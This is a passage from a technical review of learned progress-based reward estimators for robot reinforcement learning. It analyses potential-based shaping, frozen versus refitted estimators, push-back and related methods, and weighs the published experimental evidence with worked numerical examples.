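The added term is the discounted difference reward from earlier, and this method of adding it to a true reward is called potential-based shaping. To see why it is safe, let Q(s, a) be the highest total of true reward that the robot can expect after making movement a in state s. The added terms have a discounted total of −Φ(s), as shown earlier for the difference reward, so the new total is

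Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The subtracted term is the same for every action available in s, so the ranking of the actions does not change. This result holds however wrong Φ is, but it assumes that Φ stays fixed, which is true of a frozen estimator.

Suppose an arm starts in front of a closed drawer and can either open it or jam the gripper against the cabinet. It then stays in whichever state it has reached. The true reward is 1 for opening the drawer and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. A faulty estimator scores the start 0.2, the jammed gripper 0.8 and the open drawer 0.6. The discounted totals are:

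| Reward | Jammed gripper | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 |
| True reward plus shaping | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| True reward plus level reward | 8 | 7 |
| Shaping alone | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Level reward alone | 8 | 6 |

Shaping subtracts 0.2 from both totals, so opening the drawer remains better by 1. For the jammed gripper, the shaping reward is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52 on arrival and 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08 at each later step. The discounted sum of those later losses is −0.72, so shaping adds up to 0.52 − 0.72 = −0.2.

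Without the true reward, shaping gives opening the drawer and jamming the gripper the same return, so training doesn't favor opening the drawer. This would happen even with a perfect estimator, because the shaping theorem only guarantees that shaping preserves preferences already in the true reward. A level reward does break the tie, but it gives the higher return to the outcome the estimator scores higher, so the arm learns to jam the gripper.

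The level reward also outweighs the true reward when the two are added. This matters for *ReWiND* because Zhang and colleagues add the score itself at each step, not the shaping term. A large enough success bonus can still produce the right behaviour, but the theorem does not guarantee it. They mention an earlier system, Foundation Actor-Critic, that does use a vision-language model's scores for potential-based shaping.

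If the attempt ended as soon as the arm reached either state, the shaping terms would total 0.52 for the jammed gripper and 0.34 for the open drawer, because the later losses would not be subtracted. A large enough error in the final score could then outweigh the true reward. To prevent this, the designer has to count the potential of a final state as zero, which brings both totals back to −0.2.

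Even correct shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, can make that policy harder to learn. An arm that has not yet discovered how to open the drawer still receives 0.52 for jamming the gripper, and may need many attempts to learn that the reward does not last. A bad potential can therefore slow training or leave a short run stuck in the wrong behaviour.

### What freezing makes easier

A frozen estimator gives the training algorithm a stationary target. Many algorithms train a critic, a second network that predicts the total reward still to come. If the reward for an image changes, the critic's earlier predictions become wrong even if the policy has not changed. With a frozen estimator, the rewards in the replay buffer also stay valid. Zhang and colleagues could therefore score their demonstrations once, use them to train a starting policy, and in some runs reuse them during online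 training.

Freezing also makes runs easier to reproduce and compare. Lee and colleagues and Liang and colleagues have released their models, so other laboratories can reproduce their scores on the same videos. A frozen estimator uses the same scale from the first day of training to the last, so a rise in reward cannot come from a change in the scale. Luo and colleagues relied on this stability when they used scores from before training to predict which failures would become more frequent. A model available only through a company's online service is less dependable because the company can change or withdraw it.

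RoboReward does not train its estimator while the robot learns. Lee and colleagues describe their method of creating and checking labels as too slow and complicated to run inside a reinforcement learning loop. Once trained, the estimator grades an attempt in a single pass through the network. Large models can still be slow to use, so the system in *Large Reward Models* queries its reward model only every few steps and repeats the last reward in between.

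Freezing a small estimator saves only a little computation. The trainable part of ReWiND's estimator has only four layers and needed 2,000 training steps for the simulated tasks. The lack of labels for the policy's own frames would be a harder problem than the computation needed for further updates.

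## What does refitting on the policy's own rollouts do to the scores?

Four methods penalise the policy's own frames in different ways. Lee and colleagues (2021) set the target goal-proximity score for these frames to zero. Ayalew and colleagues set it to nine tenths of the estimator's current score. *ProgAgent* pulls the score towards a wide bell curve centred on zero. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) leaves the progress score unchanged and trains a separate classifier on the rollouts.

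All four methods refit on both expert frames and the policy's frames. The expert and the policy often produce the same observation, such as a gripper just in front of a drawer handle. The effect of refitting on that observation's score depends on how often each of them produces it.

### A target of zero

Lee and colleagues first fit the estimator f to expert demonstrations alone. Each later refit minimises the sum of two averages:

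(average over expert frames of [f(o) − y(o)]²) + (average over rollout frames of [f(o)]²).

Here y(o) is the expert label, 0.95 raised to the number of steps remaining. The first average keeps the scores of expert frames close to their labels. The second pulls down the score of every frame the policy produces, even when the gripper is a centimetre from the handle.

An observation that is equally common in the demonstrations and the rollouts has two equally weighted targets, y from the demonstrations and 0 from the rollouts. The squared error is smallest at their average, so the score settles at y/2, as Lee and colleagues point out. A frame ten steps before the goal has a demonstration label of about 0.60, so its score settles at about 0.30.

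### A target of nine tenths

Push-back lowers scores more gradually. Ayalew and colleagues draw start, current and goal images from recent rollouts, compute the estimator's score μ, and set the target to βμ. The decay factor β can range from 0 to 1, and they use 0.9. For example, a missed grasp with a score of 0.80 gets a target of 0.72. Once its score has fallen to 0.72, the next target is 0.65. The rule lowers accurate scores by the same proportion as inflated ones.

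The network being trained produces the target, but the training algorithm has to treat the target as a fixed number during each update. Otherwise the target would fall along with the score. With squared errors, the loss would then be (1 − β)²μ², and at β = 0.9 its gradient with respect to the score would be a tenth as large as with a fixed target.

This estimator predicts a Gaussian, and its loss is the KL divergence of that Gaussian from a target Gaussian. The size of the gradient on the predicted mean is the distance between the predicted and target means, divided by the predicted variance. That variance is the same for the expert and rollout targets, so it cancels when their gradients balance, and the predicted mean settles where it would under squared error.

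The target curve for rollout frames is narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.01 when the start and goal images are 100 frames apart. Push-back therefore trains the estimator to be fairly confident in its lowered score on frames that only the policy visits.

The version of the paper published at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025 keeps the 2024 preprint's update rule and its β of 0.9. It adds comparisons with more rival methods and refers to a test of different β values. In that test, which used a simulated hammering task and a single random seed, Ayalew and colleagues found that 0.9 gave higher rewards than the other values.

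The supplement describes β = 0 as the method without push-back, but in the published formula β = 0 sets the target to zero, which gives the strongest push, and β = 1 removes the push. The runs labeled β = 0 therefore probably did not test a zero target. In the conference abstract, Ayalew and colleagues describe pushing back "high-variance predictions", but the rule in the paper applies to every sampled rollout frame, however confident the prediction.

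### Where the score settles

For a given observation, let a be its weight among the expert frames, b its weight among the rollout frames, and y its average expert label. If a refit uses the same number of frames from each source, a and b are simply how common the observation is in each. With a rollout target t, the refit minimises

a(f − y)² + b(f − t)².

The minimum is a weighted average of the two targets:

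f = (a·y + b·t) / (a + b).

Setting t to zero gives a·y/(a + b), the score under the rule of Lee and colleagues. With push-back, the target depends on the previous score, so the score changes from one refit to the next:

f_new = (a·y + b·β·f_old) / (a + b).

Suppose a frame has an expert label of 0.6, starts with a score of 0.6 and is equally common in both sources. The first rollout target is 0.54, and the refit gives 0.57, halfway between 0.54 and 0.6. The next target is 0.513, which gives about 0.557, and the one after that gives about 0.550. The drops become smaller because the expert label pulls harder as the score moves away from it. The score stops changing when f_new equals f_old, which happens at

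f = a·y / (a + (1 − β)·b).

For this frame, the resting score is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.545. The formula reduces to the rule of Lee and colleagues when β is 0. Setting β to 1 leaves the score at y wherever expert data exist. At β = 0.9, ten rollout frames lower the resting score as much as one frame with a target of zero would.

| Rollout weight compared with expert weight | Target of zero | Push-back with β = 0.9 |
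|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 0.90y | 0.99y |
| Equal | 0.50y | 0.91y |
| 9 times | 0.10y | 0.53y |
| 99 times | 0.01y | 0.09y |

Push-back has little effect on the scores of frames the policy visits about as often as the expert does. But if the policy spends most of its time in front of the handle, the score there can fall by half or more, even though the expert passes through that position in every successful attempt.

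The same effect weakens the incentive to wait under a level reward. An arm that holds a drawer four fifths open makes that observation much more common in the rollouts than in the expert videos. When the observation has nine times as much weight in the rollouts as in the expert videos, push-back lowers its score from 0.80 to 0.42. The original score may have been correct, in which case refitting discourages waiting by making the score less accurate.

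### Frames that only the policy visits

If an observation never appears in the expert videos, a is zero and no expert label keeps its score from falling. With a target of zero, one complete refit lowers the score to zero. With push-back, each complete refit multiplies the score by 0.9, so ten refits leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original. A missed grasp that starts at 0.80 falls to 0.58 after three refits, below an accurately scored frame at 0.60, and to 0.28 after ten.

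Push-back lowers the scores of these frames but keeps their order. Two failures that score 0.80 and 0.40 fall to 0.28 and 0.14, so the policy still receives more reward for the first. This helps if the first failure really was closer to success. If the estimator scored it too high, push-back shrinks the mistake but doesn't remove it. A target of zero removes both the mistake and any useful ranking.

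With enough refits, push-back also brings the scores of these frames close to zero, including frames from a valid way of opening the drawer that the expert never used. If the policy stops producing a frame, neither rule pushes its score any further, and no expert label restores it.

### Two simplifying assumptions

This calculation assumes that each refit continues until the loss reaches its minimum. The algorithm of Ayalew and colleagues instead alternates single updates on expert and rollout frames, so the score moves only part of the way. Small steps still lead to the same resting score, because it is the point where the two pulls cancel:

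a(y − f) = (1 − β)·b·f.

The speed depends on the step size. The 35% figure is for ten complete refits, and a real run may need many more updates to get that far. The policy also keeps changing during training, which changes b, so the resting score can move, or training can end, before the estimator reaches it. Lee and colleagues mention stopping early and reducing the learning rate as ways to limit how much the estimator lowers the scores of successful rollouts.

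The calculation also assumes that refitting one frame leaves the scores of other frames unchanged, even if the images are similar. Suppose a successful grasp appears only in the expert videos, with a label of 0.6 and a weight of 1, and a missed grasp appears only in the rollouts, with a weight of 9. An estimator that can tell them apart will eventually score the successful grasp at 0.6 and the missed one close to 0. If the camera hardly shows the difference, the estimator has to give both the same score, which is 0.06 with a target of zero and 0.32 with push-back. Refitting then lowers the reward for successful grasps as well as missed ones.

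Similarity can also keep scores from collapsing. Lee and colleagues tested their estimator in a grid of four rooms, using demonstrations that covered half of the possible starting and goal positions. After 250,000 steps of policy training, with a target of zero for every frame from the policy, the estimator still gave high scores near the goal and lower scores farther away. This result comes from a map of scores for a single goal, but it suggests that the expert labels can affect the scores of many more positions than the calculation allows for.

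### How the reward moves along the task

A policy that is still learning produces many frames from the start of a task and few from the end. Refitting therefore lowers the early scores most. The table shows an invented example for the drawer task, with linear labels and scores that have settled:

| Stage | Expert label | Rollout weight compared with expert weight | Target of zero | Push-back with β = 0.9 |
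|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper near the handle | 0.25 | 9 times | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Handle gripped | 0.50 | 3 times | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Drawer half open | 0.75 | Equal | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Drawer open | 1.00 | No rollout frames | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under a difference reward, opening a half-open drawer the rest of the way earns 0.25 before refitting. After refitting, it earns about 0.6 with a target of zero and about 0.3 with push-back. Refitting moves part of the reward from the stages the policy already reaches to the stage it hasn't reached yet.

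The larger reward at the end only helps if the policy can reach it. With a target of zero, an arm that is still learning to reach the handle gets a score of 0.03 when it succeeds, instead of 0.25. A score that small may be hard to detect among the estimator's other errors.

If the policy later produces every stage as often as the expert does, refitting multiplies all the scores by the same factor, 0.5 or 0.91. The scores then return to their original proportions, but the rewards are smaller.

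### A wide bell curve as the target

*ProgAgent* uses the same kind of expert loss as Ayalew and colleagues, but its target for rollout frames stays fixed. This target, called a prior, is a bell curve with a mean of zero and a large standard deviation S. It is meant to lower the scores of unfamiliar frames and make the estimator less confident about them. A weight w, which the paper calls β, scales this part of the loss. It has a different role from the decay factor in push-back.

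The KL divergence depends on which of the two curves comes first, and *ProgAgent* reverses their order for rollout frames. This changes how strongly the loss pulls on the predicted mean μ. If σ is the standard deviation of the predicted curve, the pulls are:

- towards the expert label: a(y − μ)/σ²
- towards zero: w·b·μ/S²

They cancel at

μ = a·y / (a + w·b·σ²/S²).

An estimator trained on expert videos usually predicts a much narrower curve than the prior on frames those videos cover. If σ is 0.1 and S is 1, σ²/S² is 1/100. With w = 1 and equal expert and rollout weights, the score settles at 0.99y, as it would under push-back with β = 0.99. The wide prior therefore has little effect on the score where the estimator has expert data.

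That protection is limited because the estimator also learns σ. The rollout part of the loss pushes the curve to widen, and the expert part pushes against this. When w·b is larger than a, the rollout part has the stronger effect and the curve widens towards the prior. The expert part's pull on the mean is divided by σ², so it weakens as the curve widens, and the mean drops.

Suppose the expert label is 0.6, its target curve has a standard deviation of 0.01, and S and w are both 1. With equal weights, a complete fit gives a predicted standard deviation of about 0.11 and a score of 0.99y. If the rollout weight is twice the expert weight, the standard deviation grows to about 0.77 and the score falls to 0.46y. If the rollout weight is nine times the expert weight, the score is 0.11y, almost as low as with a target of zero.

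A smaller w raises the threshold at which the protection fails. With w = 0.1, it fails only if an observation is more than ten times as common in the rollouts as in the expert videos. *ProgAgent* acknowledges that w needs careful tuning for different sets of tasks.

On frames that only the policy visits, a complete fit gives a mean of zero and a standard deviation of S. Small updates may take a long time to reach that fit. When S and w are both 1 and the predicted standard deviation is 0.1, the pull on the mean is a tenth as strong as it is with push-back at β = 0.9.

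The reward in *ProgAgent* is the discounted change in the predicted mean. It does not include the width of the curve, so lower confidence has no direct effect on the policy. If refitting widened the curve for a missed grasp but left its mean at 0.8, the reward would stay the same.

*ProgAgent* plots scores after training for three attempts at pressing a button. The scores rise in an expert attempt and in a successful attempt by the policy, but stay low in a failed one. Scores should follow this pattern if the prior has little effect on familiar, successful frames. But the plot contains only one attempt of each kind, and the paper describes the curves partly as expected results. The plot also lacks curves for the same attempts from an estimator trained only on expert videos, so it can't show how much of the difference came from refitting.

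### A fixed progress score and a separate classifier

Yang and colleagues train their progress estimator to put frames in order. They take pairs of frames from the same expert video and train a network to give the later frame a higher number u. With u set to zero for the start of the task, the progress score is

p(o) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(o))).

Here p is the estimated probability that an image comes later in the task than the starting image. It is 0.5 at the start and approaches 1 as u increases. The network finishes training before policy training begins, so p stays frozen.

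The second network is a classifier, D, which estimates the probability that a frame came from an expert video instead of a rollout. At regular intervals during policy training, Yang and colleagues update D on a batch of expert frames and a batch from the replay buffer. They combine the two networks in the reward

r(o) = log p(o) + α[log D(o) − log(1 − D(o))],

where α sets the strength of the classifier's contribution. They derive this formula from a policy objective that rewards progress and penalises the KL divergence between the policy's observations and the expert's. For an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of frames from each source, D/(1 − D) equals a/b, so the reward becomes

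r(o) = log p(o) + α·log(a/b).

The classifier's term is zero for an observation that is equally common in the expert videos and the policy's rollouts. The term raises the reward if the observation is more common in the expert videos and lowers it if the observation is more common in the rollouts. An observation nine times as common in the rollouts lowers the reward by about 2.2α. For observations that only the policy produces, the deduction has no limit in theory, although a real classifier rarely becomes completely certain.

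These deductions can easily outweigh the reward for progress. Over the whole task, log p increases from log 0.5 to log 1, a gain of about 0.69. With α = 1, the deduction is just as large for an observation that is twice as common in the rollouts as in the expert videos. A smaller α gives progress more relative weight but makes it easier for the policy to exploit errors in p.

Because p is frozen, an engineer can check whether a fall in the reward came from lower progress or from the classifier. In the other three methods, the same network represents both progress and how often the policy visits a frame, so an engineer can't tell from its score alone which one changed.

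Yang and colleagues illustrate the separate roles of the progress estimator and the classifier in a two-dimensional maze with two walls and 20 expert demonstrations. The frozen progress estimator gave falsely high scores to areas the expert had never visited, and moving towards higher scores did not always lead to the goal. At first, the classifier mostly favoured the right half of the maze. After policy training, it gave higher values to positions like those in the demonstrations. This outweighed the errors that remained in the progress scores, so the combined reward was lower elsewhere.

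The networks in the maze received the agent's position directly. A classifier that works from camera images can also pick up differences unrelated to the task. Yang and colleagues report that theirs is sensitive to background changes and moving scenes. If someone puts a lamp on the table after the expert videos are recorded, the classifier may learn to recognise rollouts by the lamp, which would lower the reward for opening the drawer even if the progress score stayed the same.

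## Do refitted estimators train better policies than frozen ones?

In most published comparisons, a refitted estimator trains a better policy than the same estimator kept frozen. Four robotics projects have trained policies both ways, all in simulation: Lee and colleagues in 2021, Ayalew and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and *ProgAgent*. They report most results as curves or bars without exact figures.

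Comparing two different estimators doesn't show whether refitting helps. For example, Ayalew and colleagues tested Time-Contrastive Networks (TCN), a rival method that learns only from expert videos, and it failed on all six of their tasks. They attribute the failure to the lack of training on rollouts. But their own estimator, without push-back, beat every rival on two of those tasks, so the lack of rollouts can't be the whole explanation.

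### Where refitting helped

The clearest result comes from a simulated arm that has to pick up a block and carry it to a target. Lee and colleagues trained their estimator on 1,000 demonstrations, then varied the positions of the block and target more widely than the demonstrations had, so the policy regularly met situations the expert had never faced. The policy succeeded in about 75% of attempts, averaged over five training runs, when the estimator was refitted, but failed to learn the task when the estimator was frozen after its initial training.

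Skipping the initial training did much less harm. When Lee and colleagues fitted the estimator only during policy training, the policy still learned, but more slowly. They report similar results on their other tasks, which include navigating a maze and turning a block in a robot hand.

On the same block task, a discriminator trained on rollouts without progress labels produced a success rate of only 1.4%. This suggests that the policy needed both the labels and the rollouts, though the comparison isn't exact because the discriminator's reward also used a different formula.

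Ayalew and colleagues tested push-back on six Meta-World tasks, with 100 expert rollouts for each. They trained policies for 1.5 million steps with DrQ-v2, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from camera images and reuses past rollouts. The policies received only the estimator's reward, but the researchers judged them by the benchmark's own reward and success rate, so the lower scores under push-back don't distort the comparison.

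Push-back helped most on the door-opening and hammer tasks. Without it, the estimator still trained better policies than any rival method on the drawer-opening and point-reaching tasks. On the reaching task, the return fell late in training, and it fell further with push-back.

Each point on the success-rate curves averages 50 attempts, ten from each of five training runs. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, even before counting differences between training runs. Small gaps between two curves could therefore be noise.

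Ayalew and colleagues suggest that the door and hammer tasks gained more because they require a finer distinction between expert behaviour and the policy's attempts. The arm's pose may be part of the reason. An estimator that used only the pose would score the reaching task correctly, because that task only requires bringing the gripper to a point. On the hammer task, it would overrate an arm that made the right movements with an empty gripper, and push-back could lower that score. The drawer result fits this explanation less well, because an arm can also make the opening movement without holding the handle.

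Yang and colleagues compared a frozen progress score with the same score plus their refitted classifier on eight Meta-World tasks, with three training runs for each. The combined reward clearly outperformed the other methods, including the frozen score, on four tasks: using a hammer, opening a drawer, pressing a button and assembling parts. The classifier therefore appears to have helped on those four. On the other four, they compare the combined reward only with the best rival, so the classifier's contribution is unclear.

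Neither project's real-robot experiments fill the gap. Yang and colleagues compared their combined reward with an adversarial imitation method, but not with the progress score alone. Ayalew and colleagues trained their estimator on kitchen videos and froze it. They then used its scores to weight the frames of 40 recorded demonstrations per task, half of them failures, and trained a policy to imitate the weighted recordings. The estimator never processed the policy's own attempts, so these tests provide no evidence about push-back.

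### What the other run leaves out

In their run without refitting, Lee and colleagues stopped all training of the estimator once policy training began. Their comparison therefore combines the effect of training on rollout frames with the effect of further training on expert frames.

*ProgAgent* tests the effect of removing only the rollout frames from the estimator's training. Its policy learns to press a button, then open a door, then close a window, and the comparison uses the final policy. The complete system closed the window in 72.6% of attempts. Setting the weight of the rollout loss to zero lowered that rate substantially, though the paper shows the size of the drop only in a bar chart. The estimator kept learning from expert videos in both versions, so neither was frozen. This makes the comparison a better test of the rollout data, because further training on expert videos can't explain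 the difference.

The average success rate across all three tasks also fell, but this drop is harder to interpret because the policy may have learned the earlier tasks less well or forgotten more of them. *ProgAgent* kept both of its methods for reducing forgetting switched on in this comparison.

The evidence from *ProgAgent* deserves less weight than the other results. The paper presents some of its score curves as expected results. Its introduction also claims results on six Meta-World tasks and a real robot, but its experiments section covers only three simulated tasks.

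Ayalew and colleagues don't specify whether their estimator kept training on expert frames when they removed push-back. If it did, their comparison resembles the one in *ProgAgent*. Otherwise, they compared push-back with a frozen estimator, just as Lee and colleagues compared their own form of refitting with a frozen estimator.

It is also slightly uncertain what the experiment compared, because the "β = 0" label in Ayalew and colleagues' supplement is confusing. If the code followed the published formula, the run "without push-back" actually used a target of zero, and the experiment compared gentle refitting with severe refitting.

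### One task, two very different results

*ProgAgent* and the experiments of Ayalew and colleagues both include a door-opening task, but their results differ widely. *ProgAgent* reports a success rate of 60.3% for GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), a standard method that both projects test, and 73.5% for its own system. Ayalew and colleagues report that almost all the rival methods failed entirely on the task. *ProgAgent* also reports 49.2% for TCN, which failed on every task in Ayalew and colleagues' experiments.

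Several differences between the experiments could contribute:

- **Learning algorithm.** *ProgAgent* uses PPO, an algorithm that learns from the latest rollouts, while Ayalew and colleagues use DrQ-v2.
- **Amount of practice.** *ProgAgent* runs thousands of simulated environments in parallel, so its policies may have practised for far more than 1.5 million steps.
- **Earlier tasks.** In *ProgAgent*, the door is one of a sequence of tasks, and a policy that has already learned to press a button may find the handle sooner. Ayalew and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task.
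- **Reward.** *ProgAgent* uses a difference reward, while Ayalew and colleagues use a level reward with an uncertainty penalty.

The reward difference can't explain GAIL's result, because GAIL doesn't use a progress score. More training is a plausible explanation. *ProgAgent* attributes part of its lead over other methods to the amount of experience its parallel system can process, which suggests that the methods in its table may not all have trained for equally long.

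The methods also rank differently in the two papers. In *ProgAgent*, GAIL did better than Yang and colleagues' method on all three tasks. In Yang and colleagues' real-robot tests, GAIL failed outright on three of six tasks that their method learned.

These discrepancies limit what an engineer can conclude from the size of any single gain. GAIL's discriminator also trains on the policy's rollouts. In *ProgAgent*'s experiment, a policy trained with such a discriminator opened the door most of the time without any estimate of progress, while in the other experiment the discriminator probably contributed little. The benefit of adding rollouts to a progress estimator's training data could differ just as much between the two experiments. A fair test must use the same learning algorithm, amount of practice and sequence of tasks for the frozen and refitted estimators.

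### Refitting with checked answers

In a related case from language models, refitting doesn't require giving every rollout a low label. A process reward model scores the individual steps of a written solution, much as a progress estimator scores the stages of a physical task. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) trains such a model alongside a language model that solves reasoning problems.

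Labels for individual steps are expensive. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* notes that estimating each step's value by sampling, instead of using human annotation, takes about ten times as many rollouts per step. Cui and colleagues avoid step labels by training the reward model only on whether the final answer is correct, which a program can check. From that result, the model learns to score each token (a word or part of a word). The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the reward model scores the current batch of solutions at each training iteration.

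This method counts a correct solution as a success even though the policy produced it, whereas push-back lowers the target for the policy's attempt to open a drawer whether or not it succeeds.

In the main result of Cui and colleagues, their method raised the average score on several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the language model before reinforcement learning. That gain includes everything reinforcement learning contributed, so it does not measure the value of refitting. Isolating refitting would require a comparison with a second policy trained for equally long on a frozen copy of the same reward model.

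Even if a refitted estimator had a clear advantage over a frozen copy, that result would not carry over directly to push-back. It would support refitting with accurate outcome labels, but most robots have no equivalent of a program that checks the answer.

### Three changes at once

Refitting changes at least three things, any of which could affect the success rate. The estimator receives on-policy negatives, which are frames from the current policy's rollouts with low progress labels. It also gets more training than the frozen estimator. Finally, the policy receives smaller rewards because the negatives lower the estimator's scores.

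Refitting is intended to help by providing on-policy negatives, which include failures the policy has only recently learned and that negatives from an earlier policy might miss.

A refitted estimator could also do better simply because it was trained for longer. If the initial training ended too early, more updates on expert frames would improve the estimator whether or not it was also trained on the agent's rollouts. More updates could also make it worse, because 100 expert rollouts are few enough for a network to memorise. *ProgAgent* keeps the expert training in both versions, but the version with push-back still gets additional updates from the rollout loss.

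Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but shrinking the scores can change it when the reward also contains a penalty that doesn't shrink. Suppose one state has a score of 0.8 and an uncertainty penalty of 0.15, while another has a score of 0.6 and no penalty. Their rewards are 0.65 and 0.60. If refitting halves both scores but leaves the penalty alone, the rewards become 0.25 and 0.30. The state with the more certain score now has the higher reward, although refitting hasn't changed the order of the scores.

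This could matter in the experiments of Ayalew and colleagues, whose reward includes a penalty for uncertainty. Push-back trains the estimator to predict a narrow curve for rollout frames, so on those frames the policy may receive both less reward for progress and a smaller penalty for uncertainty.

Scale is a less likely explanation for the result on the block task. Lee and colleagues used PPO, and most versions of PPO rescale their estimates of how good each action is before updating the policy, which removes most of the effect of a uniform change in reward. Their uncertainty penalty was also small, with a coefficient of 0.001 in the best setting, so a change of scale is unlikely to have turned complete failure into 75% success. However, their experiment does not separate the effect of the negatives from that of the additional training.

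### A control run with old negatives

The most useful control would refit the estimator on old rollouts. Researchers would record a large set of rollouts from the starting policy before training it. During training, the control would get as many updates as the estimator refitted on new rollouts, with the same loss and number of expert frames. But all its negatives would come from the recorded set, so its training data would exclude failures that the policy develops later.

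The control's rewards also have to match the refitted run's in size. At each refit, the researchers can score a sample of frames from the refitted run with both estimators. If the refitted estimator averages 0.35 and the control estimator averages 0.50, they multiply the control's scores by 0.7 until the next refit. They don't scale any uncertainty penalty, because push-back shrinks the score relative to the penalty and the control should reproduce that. The runs then differ only in whether the negatives come from the current policy.

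Adding three simpler runs would separate the other changes as well:

| Run | Estimator updates during policy training | Source of negatives | Reward scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None | None | Original |
| Frozen, rescaled | None | None | Matched to refitted run |
| Expert frames only | As many as in refitted run | None | Matched to refitted run |
| Old negatives | As many as in refitted run | Starting policy | Matched to refitted run |
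| Refitted | Full number | Current policy | Its own |

Each run changes one thing from the run above it. If rescaling a frozen estimator gave the same success rate as refitting, an engineer could adjust the reward and skip the refits. If old negatives worked as well as new ones, it would be enough to collect rollouts once, train the estimator on them and freeze it before policy training. Refitting throughout training would be worthwhile only if the last run did clearly better than the run with old negatives.

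Refitting lowers the scores of frequently visited stages more than those of rare ones. A single multiplier can match the average score but can't reproduce this uneven change. That is acceptable in a control, because the unevenness is part of the negatives' effect.

The test would need more training runs than these projects used. Suppose success rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With five runs for each version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 9.5 points, so even a gain of 15 points could be chance. Twenty runs for each version would reduce the standard error to about 4.7 points but require 100 training runs for one task. The door and hammer tasks would be the best ones to start with because push-back helped most there.

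## Why can refitting punish a policy that succeeds?

Push-back lowers the scores of the policy's frames whether or not the policy succeeds. This may help explain why Ayalew and colleagues saw the return fall further with push-back than without it on the task of moving the gripper to a point. The policy already had a high success rate after about 150,000 steps, a tenth of its training, and the return fell from then on.

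Ayalew and colleagues suggest that push-back kept penalising the policy after its behaviour had come close to the expert's, but they did not test this hypothesis. The return also fell somewhat in the run without push-back, so push-back can't be the whole cause.

The hypothesis also requires scores to drop more for finished states than for nearly finished ones, because a uniform drop would barely change which actions the policy learns. This could happen if an arm that reaches the goal quickly and stays there produces far more frames of the finished task than the expert videos contain. By the resting-score formula, a finished state with nine times the expert's weight settles at 0.53, while a state just short of the goal, with a label of 0.8 and equal weight, settles at 0.73. A level reward then gives the arm more for hovering near the goal than for reaching it. Comparing the estimator's scores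 for successful rollouts before and after the peak would show whether this happened.

### Labels that depend on who acted

A false negative is an observation of real progress that gets a low label only because the policy produced it. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for whole successful attempts. Labelling a policy's rollouts as failures is correct while the policy always fails, but 5% of those labels are wrong when it succeeds 5% of the time, and 90% are wrong when it succeeds 90% of the time. A discriminator can then tell the expert from the policy only by incidental features of the demonstrations, and it may reward successes as little as failures.

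Failed attempts can contain false negatives too. An arm that reaches the handle, grips it and then lets go makes progress for most of the attempt, but push-back also lowers the scores of the frames that show this progress.

To measure the damage, Żołna and colleagues trained agents in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows written instructions. They used a form of GAIL whose discriminator judged whole attempts. In one version, they used the environment's record of success to remove successful rollouts from the discriminator's negative examples. The agent itself never received that record as a reward. The table shows success rates with the smallest sets of demonstrations, about 2,000 to 5,500 per task:

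| Training method | Go to an object | Pick up an object by location | Put one object next to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAIL | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| GAIL with successful rollouts removed | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong instructions and a finish detector | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

Removing the successes produced a large gain on all three tasks. With 64 times as many demonstrations, the gain shrank to between 1 and 2.5 percentage points, perhaps because a discriminator can't memorise a large set so easily. Ayalew and colleagues had only 100 demonstrations per task, but their estimator also learned from progress labels, which GAIL doesn't use. The size of the effect in BabyAI is therefore a poor guide to its size under push-back.

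### Routes the expert never took

Refitting can also suppress a route better than the expert's. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* considers demonstrators limited by their controls, such as a person using a joystick that moves a robot arm along one axis at a time. The robot can move along several axes at once, so its best route may pass through positions that no demonstration contains. The paper argues that the zero target of Lee and colleagues (2021) discourages the exploration needed to find such a route.

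In the paper's grid world, the only demonstration follows the top row and the right-hand column to the goal in 32 steps. The agent can get there in 24 by moving diagonally. Suppose the demonstrated route keeps its labels, 0.95 raised to the number of steps remaining, and the policy discounts a plain difference reward at 0.99 per step. The agent then earns 0.66 on the demonstrated route. On the diagonal, it would earn 0.72 with accurate scores, but only 0.60 if every frame between the start and the goal scores zero. In that case, it loses 0.19 on the first diagonal step and receives nothing more until it reaches the goal.

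The paper's method, LfCD-GRIP, gives some of these frames a better label. To find policy frames with reliable scores, it first scores each frame several times using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and measures the variance of the scores. It treats a frame's score as reliable if this variance is below the highest variance found on any expert frame.

LfCD-GRIP then fills in the labels between two trusted frames of the same rollout. Suppose one trusted frame scores 0.36 (20 steps remaining) and a later one scores 0.66 (eight steps remaining). If the agent took six steps between them, the frame halfway between gets the label for 14 steps remaining, which is 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49. The agent earns reward for covering 12 of the expert's steps in six of its own. Frames without a trusted frame on each side still have a target of zero.

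Low variance doesn't guarantee an accurate score. If every dropout version of the network scores a missed grasp as a successful one, the frame showing it becomes trusted and raises the labels of the frames leading up to it. One unusual expert frame with high variance can also loosen the test for every policy frame.

To limit such errors early on, LfCD-GRIP starts by replacing all the filled-in labels with zeros, then does so less and less often as training continues. Without this precaution, the policy did not learn to complete a simulated picking task.

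Adding a penalty for every step, to favour short routes, did little to reduce the number of steps in a simulated maze where the demonstrator could accelerate only slowly. The method with zero targets took 112 steps on average without a penalty, and between 111 and 119 with penalties of three different sizes. LfCD-GRIP averaged 101 steps.

The demonstrator in that maze needed 264 steps, so a policy can far outperform its expert even with zero targets. A faster robot may still pass through many demonstrated positions, where expert labels help keep its scores up. In the grid world, the shortcut leaves the demonstrated cells altogether. LfCD-GRIP averaged 25.2 steps there, while every other method averaged more than 32.

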